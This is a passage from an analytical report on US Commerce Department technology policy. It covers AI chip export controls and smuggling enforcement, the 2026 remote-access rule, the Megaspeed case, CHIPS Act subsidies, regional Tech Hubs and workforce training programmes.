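Smuggling is a simpler problem, since chips are small and valuable. The department responded with enforcement. It said that the strike force had increased criminal enforcement actions involving hostile states by 50%, and that in 2023 BIS had imposed its largest ever standalone penalty, $300 million, on a company that shipped hard disk drives to Huawei. The increase doesn't show that the flow of chips fell, because it could reflect either better policing or more smuggling. Controls that some smugglers evade still do some good if they make chips more expensive and harder to gather in large numbers.

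The last main objection is that cooperation with allies is difficult. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks back to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Conditions for cooperation were far better then, but members still broke the rules. Most famously, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped make its submarines quieter. American penalties on allied companies then caused political crises. Biden's officials could cite the terms they had negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment, and Graves wanted controls that matched those of trading partners. But Allen and Goldston found gaps between what American law allows and what allied governments have the authority to do, so allies would need more than goodwill to match American rules.

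### What the Trump administration did with the controls

At the BIS conference in March 2025, Lutnick named China as the priority and suggested that export controls would become part of trade negotiations, according to Mondaq (2025). Both happened, and the two aims conflicted.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and foreign governments. In July it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in the spring, but in August it approved sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the law bars BIS from charging for licences. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns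 that bargaining of this kind may undermine the controls' credibility. Such bargaining also gives allies less reason to give up sales for a security rule that Washington may trade away.

The H20 decision tested the idea, found in the department's own strategy, that selling China weaker chips might keep it dependent. The early result was discouraging, as Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and urged companies to avoid it. In January 2026 the administration went further and opened a way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a decision that the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) counts among its "mixed signals". The H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the October 2023 limit, so it is not a less advanced technology in the sense the strategy intended.

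Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 leading chips remotely. The diffusion rule would have restricted such access, but the administration dropped it and had no full replacement for the next eighteen months.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips would score about 36 million, three times the threshold, even if each were only as powerful as an H100. BIS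 also imposed licence requirements on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations, and formally removed most of the diffusion rule. The Trump administration's rule is narrower than the one Biden's officials issued in January 2025, but it addresses the same problem.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not by BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such a thing. Graves had wanted Commerce, which includes BIS, at the centre of national security policy, but other agencies wrote this rule less than two years after he left.

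One reason may be the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was among Nvidia's biggest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. In a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Cantwell, who had chaired Graves's hearing, alleged that Commerce ignored months of warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. She also cited reports that the department suspended its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports a broader complaint. One source said that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce"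 and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, its first additions in more than a year. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had obeyed the rules. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

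If the allegations are true, they support Graves's argument that rules achieve little without enforcement. They do not show that the department would have done much better under Biden, because it did not list Megaspeed during his term either, though its investigation was at most about a year old by then.

### What would settle the dispute

Supporters and critics of the export controls can both explain almost any news from China. A strong Chinese model may mean that the controls failed, or that smuggled and rented chips got round them. If a model is weak, the controls may have worked, or the company may never have been going to do better. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much computing power Chinese laboratories have, and how much of it comes from licensed sales, smuggling, rented data centres and domestic chips. They would also need to know how many good AI chips Chinese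 factories can make, because a single impressive chip is little evidence of large-scale production.

The government has some of this information but now publishes less of it. BIS used to issue annual reports on trade with China but, as of August 2025, had issued none since 2022. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require them again, along with regular reports on licensing decisions and on the quality and scale of Chinese chip production. Claims about lost revenue are easier to check, because companies publish what they earn in China and what they spend on research. If research budgets keep growing while Chinese sales fall, the argument that lost sales reduce research spending will be much weaker.

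The remote-access rule offers a better test than any earlier rule of whether export controls slow Chinese AI development. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses most of those licences and Chinese laboratories then release models more slowly, their progress depended on access to American chips and the controls can cause real delay. If the laboratories switch to domestic chips without losing much time, the critics will have the better case. For the test to work, BIS would also have to publish how many H200 chips it allows into China, because a large enough number would hide the rule's effect.

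## Public money for chip factories, regional technology hubs and workers

The department's strategy was to slow China down, partly through export controls, and to "run faster" at home. Graves had much more to say about the second part. He wanted public money to rebuild American chipmaking, spread technology industries beyond a few cities, and bring in people those industries had overlooked. He argued that this would make the country richer and more secure.

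Graves made the economic case for the funding in 2022, while Congress was still debating it. In prepared remarks for a Detroit roundtable on supply chains, he said that the American share of chip production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, and that Taiwan made 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. He also said that car prices had driven a third of core inflation in 2021, mainly because carmakers could not get enough chips. China had spent about $150 billion on its own chip industry since 2014.

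In prepared remarks at a meeting with historically Black colleges and universities in Atlanta that February, Graves argued for including more people in the chip industry. He said these institutions produce a quarter of Black graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that new factories would need such graduates. He asked companies to offer internships and apprenticeships so that students would get early experience of the industry. He saw inclusion both as a matter of fairness and as a way to address a shortage of workers.

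Graves wanted a "healthy ecosystem" that would last, not just government money for "a couple big fabs", Davis reported in Semiconductor Digest from SEMICON West, the industry's trade show. He asked chipmakers to advise the department on where to invest. They knew the industry best, though they also stood to receive the money.

### How the chip money moved

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spent on chip plants and equipment. Two new offices inside NIST ran the spending programmes, one for factories and one for research.

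Micron, the only American maker of memory chips, went through each step of the factory programme. Commerce invited applications in February 2023, and its staff reviewed Micron's application on its merits. In April 2024 Commerce and Micron signed non-binding preliminary terms for up to $6.14 billion, described in the department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Micron*. The department then examined the project in detail and negotiated a contract, which it announced that December.

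Even then, Micron did not receive the money at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Semiconductors* (2026) that Commerce pays a company as it reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. Each milestone has an expected date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses that payment. If the company misses the final deadline for the whole project, Commerce may demand back what it has already paid.

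Applicants seeking $150 million or more also had to plan childcare for their factory and construction workers. Micron promised a 124-place centre near its Boise site. Graves defended this condition in a June 2024 interview with Manufacturing Dive. He said chief executives had told him that finding trained workers was their biggest concern, and that childcare was one of the main obstacles to getting people into the factories. He said providing it would give women access to the kind of job that "consistently had gone to men".

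Graves's role in the programme was mostly to argue for it. He and Raimondo lobbied Congress for the money, and he spoke to companies and colleges about how to use it. In December 2023 he predicted "multibillion-dollar investments early in 2024", according to Semafor's *Top Biden official* (2023). Commerce announced preliminary terms with Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron by the end of April, so he evidently knew the awards were coming. But no known record shows him choosing a company or setting an amount. The Micron announcement quotes him after Raimondo, and the US Department of Commerce credited her and the CHIPS offices in its account of the Biden years.

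### Delays and their causes

Critics said that the programme's social conditions slowed the factories. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found four causes of delay that affected more than one company: waiting for federal money, a shortage of skilled workers, weak customer demand, and environmental review. Childcare was not among them. But the selection process was slow. Nineteen months passed between the first funding notice and the first final award, and one applicant complained that the process had "been more complicated than expected". The critics have a point about the number of conditions, since each gave staff more to check, but their case against childcare in particular is weak.

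The shortage of workers only partly supports Graves's argument. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough specialists to install the equipment. It wanted to bring some from Taiwan. Childcare may help a factory recruit and keep operators, but it could not have produced experienced installers in time.

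The US Department of Commerce reported that by January 2025 more than three-quarters of the companies with final or preliminary awards were offering childcare, including some that did not have to. Commerce has since changed the workforce terms of nine awards, and GAO reports that the changes included removing childcare requirements. If companies that keep childcare fill jobs faster than those that drop it, Graves will have been right about its value to employers.

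### Whether companies would have built anyway

In Detroit, Graves said Samsung and Intel had indicated that their recent investments depended on the subsidy. Companies seeking subsidies have an obvious reason to say this. Samsung had announced its factory in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, nine months before the CHIPS Act became law.

The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found chip companies began hiring as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Both sides can use this finding, because the companies hired before they received any grants but seem to have done so because they expected them.

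TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory in January 2024, partly because of uncertainty about its CHIPS Act award. In December 2025 media reported that the company was bringing production forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited demand from AI customers. The subsidy probably affected where and when TSMC built, but by then the AI boom was probably the stronger influence.

The tax credit makes it harder to tell how much Commerce's grants contributed to the factories. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion covered 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas. A 25% credit on the same investment would be worth $9.25 billion if all the spending qualified, nearly twice as much as the grant.

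### Factories, chips and jobs so far

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in direct funding. Intel received almost $7.9 billion of this under special terms, and all the other companies received about $5.2 billion. Those companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by the expected date. GAO found steady progress, but another 125 milestones were still under way, nine of them behind the expected date.

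TSMC was already making advanced chips in Arizona when Graves left office. The department forecast that the United States would produce at least 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2022. Intel has since delayed its Ohio factory's opening from 2026 to 2030, so that plant will add little to the total by then. Micron has delayed its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030. In 2022 the United States had about 10% of the world's total chipmaking capacity, below the 12% that Graves had told senators the government aimed to keep.

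The evidence on jobs is weaker. The Commerce Department forecast that the programme would create about 125,000 jobs, roughly half of them open to people without a four-year degree. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, projected that 67,000 of the industry's new jobs would go unfilled by 2030. The department awarded $293 million for training and recruiting workers, but by April 2026 it had paid only $11.2 million of workforce money, to four companies. Companies may have begun more training than they have claimed for, but the department has made a slow start on a shortage that Graves considered urgent.

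### What happened to the awards after Graves left

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that it "should get rid of" the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it and raised the tax credit to 35% that summer. The law still has Republican defenders, including Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who co-wrote the original chip bill and praised its results in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (2026). Commerce also made awards to nine more projects between August 2025 and July 2026.

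The largest change was to Intel's award. In August 2025 the company gave the government 9.9% of its shares, then worth $8.9 billion, in return for money from its factory award and a separate defence programme. Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones and agreed to treat its projects as complete once Intel had spent the amount of the award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce counts all six projects as complete, although the company is still building the Ohio factory.

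The shares let taxpayers benefit if Intel recovers. Intel's chief financial officer also said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling its manufacturing business, and the government may buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of that business. Biden's officials had instead negotiated a share of unusually high profits from 27 of the first 40 projects, while keeping the milestones. If the money is meant to get factories built, the new deal looks like a poor exchange, since owning 9.9% of Intel does not let the government make the company finish them.

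Commerce changed the research programme even more. Congress had required a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Graves had described to senators in 2021. Under Biden, the department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new non-profit, to run the centre. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and began planning shared laboratories where start-ups could test designs without buying their own equipment.

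In August 2025 Lutnick's Commerce Department cancelled the award. It called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund" that the Biden administration had created illegally, according to Reuters' *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025). Natcast laid off its staff the next month. Commerce then began taking government stakes in the companies it funded, which Zhang's *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (2025) calls a "venture-capital approach". Under this approach, it awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials.

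GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative expenses because of the change. Commerce now intends to run the centre itself, but as of May 2026 it had not approached the Defense Department, which the law requires it to work with. Even if the legal objection to Natcast was sound, Commerce closed Natcast without a replacement ready. Investments in individual companies may produce something valuable, but they do not give other companies a laboratory to use.

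### The Tech Hubs

Graves's hopes for the rest of the country rested largely on the Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs, or Tech Hubs, which the same Act authorised. The EDA first designates a hub, usually a coalition of companies, universities and local governments that wants to build one industry in its region. A designated hub gets advice and can compete for a much larger grant. The EDA named 31 hubs in October 2023. Graves said in *Biden Harris Administration Designates 31 Tech Hubs Across America* (2023) that innovation and creativity "can be found in every community across America".

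In July 2024 the Commerce Department awarded $504 million to 12 of the regional technology hubs. Raimondo announced the grants in Nevada, while Graves was in Manchester, New Hampshire, to announce $44 million for a hub that works on growing human tissue for medical treatment, according to an Economic Development Administration newsletter.

Critics thought the programme spread its money too thinly. The 12 grants averaged $42 million, which is little for creating an industry and much less than Micron received for its factories. Congress deserves much of the blame. It authorised $10 billion over five years but has provided only about $1 billion, according to *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* by the Economic Development Administration (EDA). Full funding would have averaged more than $320 million for each of the 31 hubs. The department replied that the hubs had attracted nearly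 $6 billion in commitments from other sources, but that money may never be spent. With so little funding, the EDA could have made a stronger attempt in three or four places, but Graves had told senators he wanted to avoid a "handful of locations".

Graves praised the programme's work in "often-overlooked places" when he broke ground for a quantum-technology hub at the Elevate Quantum site in Colorado. But in the same speech he credited the region's leading national laboratories and thanked two universities for their help. Colorado is overlooked only in comparison with places like Silicon Valley. A hub is unlikely to succeed without such laboratories and universities, and the poorest places rarely have them.

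The Vermont Gallium Nitride Tech Hub shows how unreliable the funding was. Gallium nitride is a semiconductor that can handle higher voltages than silicon. In January 2025, six days before Biden left office, the department announced grants for six more hubs, including $23 million for the Vermont hub to develop chips and train workers. Lutnick withdrew all six grants in May, and Manufacturing Dive reported that the hubs would have to apply again for a total of $210 million.

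Lutnick called the selection "rushed, opaque, and unfair". His complaints had some substance. He said in a Commerce Department statement that the money was not yet available and that officials had relied on applications nearly a year old without telling the hubs that a competition was under way. A Commerce Department background note also records criticism from hubs that had lost and from their members of Congress. The new competition offered about $220 million and had two rounds of applications. FedScoop reported that six hubs won a combined $169 million in July 2026, but that only those in Maine and Missouri had been among the earlier winners. Vermont had waited eighteen months and got nothing. The second process was fairer to the other applicants, but it also showed regions that they may lose a federal award after an election.

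### Workers, AI and the $8 trillion claim

Graves said much less about AI skills than about jobs in chip factories. He named AI, along with chips and clean technology, as an industry the country should "lay claim" to. He was a guest on *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast presented by Miriam Vogel of EqualAI and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. The show notes list "an inclusive and ready AI workforce" among his subjects, along with standards and allies, but do not include how he would create one. In his known speeches on training, he does not discuss jobs that AI might eliminate, although the department later listed "displaced workers" among the dangers of deploying AI carelessly.

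In his 2022 symposium speech, Graves linked AI to a large potential economic gain. After mentioning biased credit models and medical imaging, he said that "these kinds of disparities" were holding the country back. He then cited a Kellogg Foundation study as showing that the economy could be $8 trillion larger by 2050 if the United States ended racial disparities in health, education, incarceration and employment.

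As Graves described it, the study estimated the benefit of closing broad social gaps. It did not estimate how much fairer AI would contribute, and AI was not one of the four areas he named. A fairer loan model might help some families buy a home or start a business, but it would do little about schools or prisons. The estimate also does not cover how a government would close these gaps or what that would cost. It supports the view that exclusion is expensive, but it is not evidence for any particular AI policy or training scheme.

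The Good Jobs Challenge, an EDA programme, offers more direct evidence on training. Graves promoted it in a speech at a Labor Department event on job quality. The programme paid for courses designed with employers who had jobs to fill. One partnership in Birmingham, Alabama, prepared marginalised people for work in healthcare. The US Department of Commerce reported that the programme had placed more than 12,000 of a planned 53,000 workers in jobs by January 2025. Its total cost of $525 million works out to about $9,900 per planned placement.

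The department also said participants were nearly doubling their previous earnings. Their median pay before training was $17,000 a year, so some would probably have found better jobs anyway as the economy recovered from the pandemic. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

FedScoop reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had proposed ending all funding for the EDA. A year later, the agency launched a $25 million pilot to teach workers AI skills (CDO Magazine, *Commerce Department Bets on AI Workforce With $25M Upskilling Push*, 2026). The pilot deals with AI more directly than any training programme Graves is known to have promoted, but its budget is about a twentieth of what the Good Jobs Challenge received.
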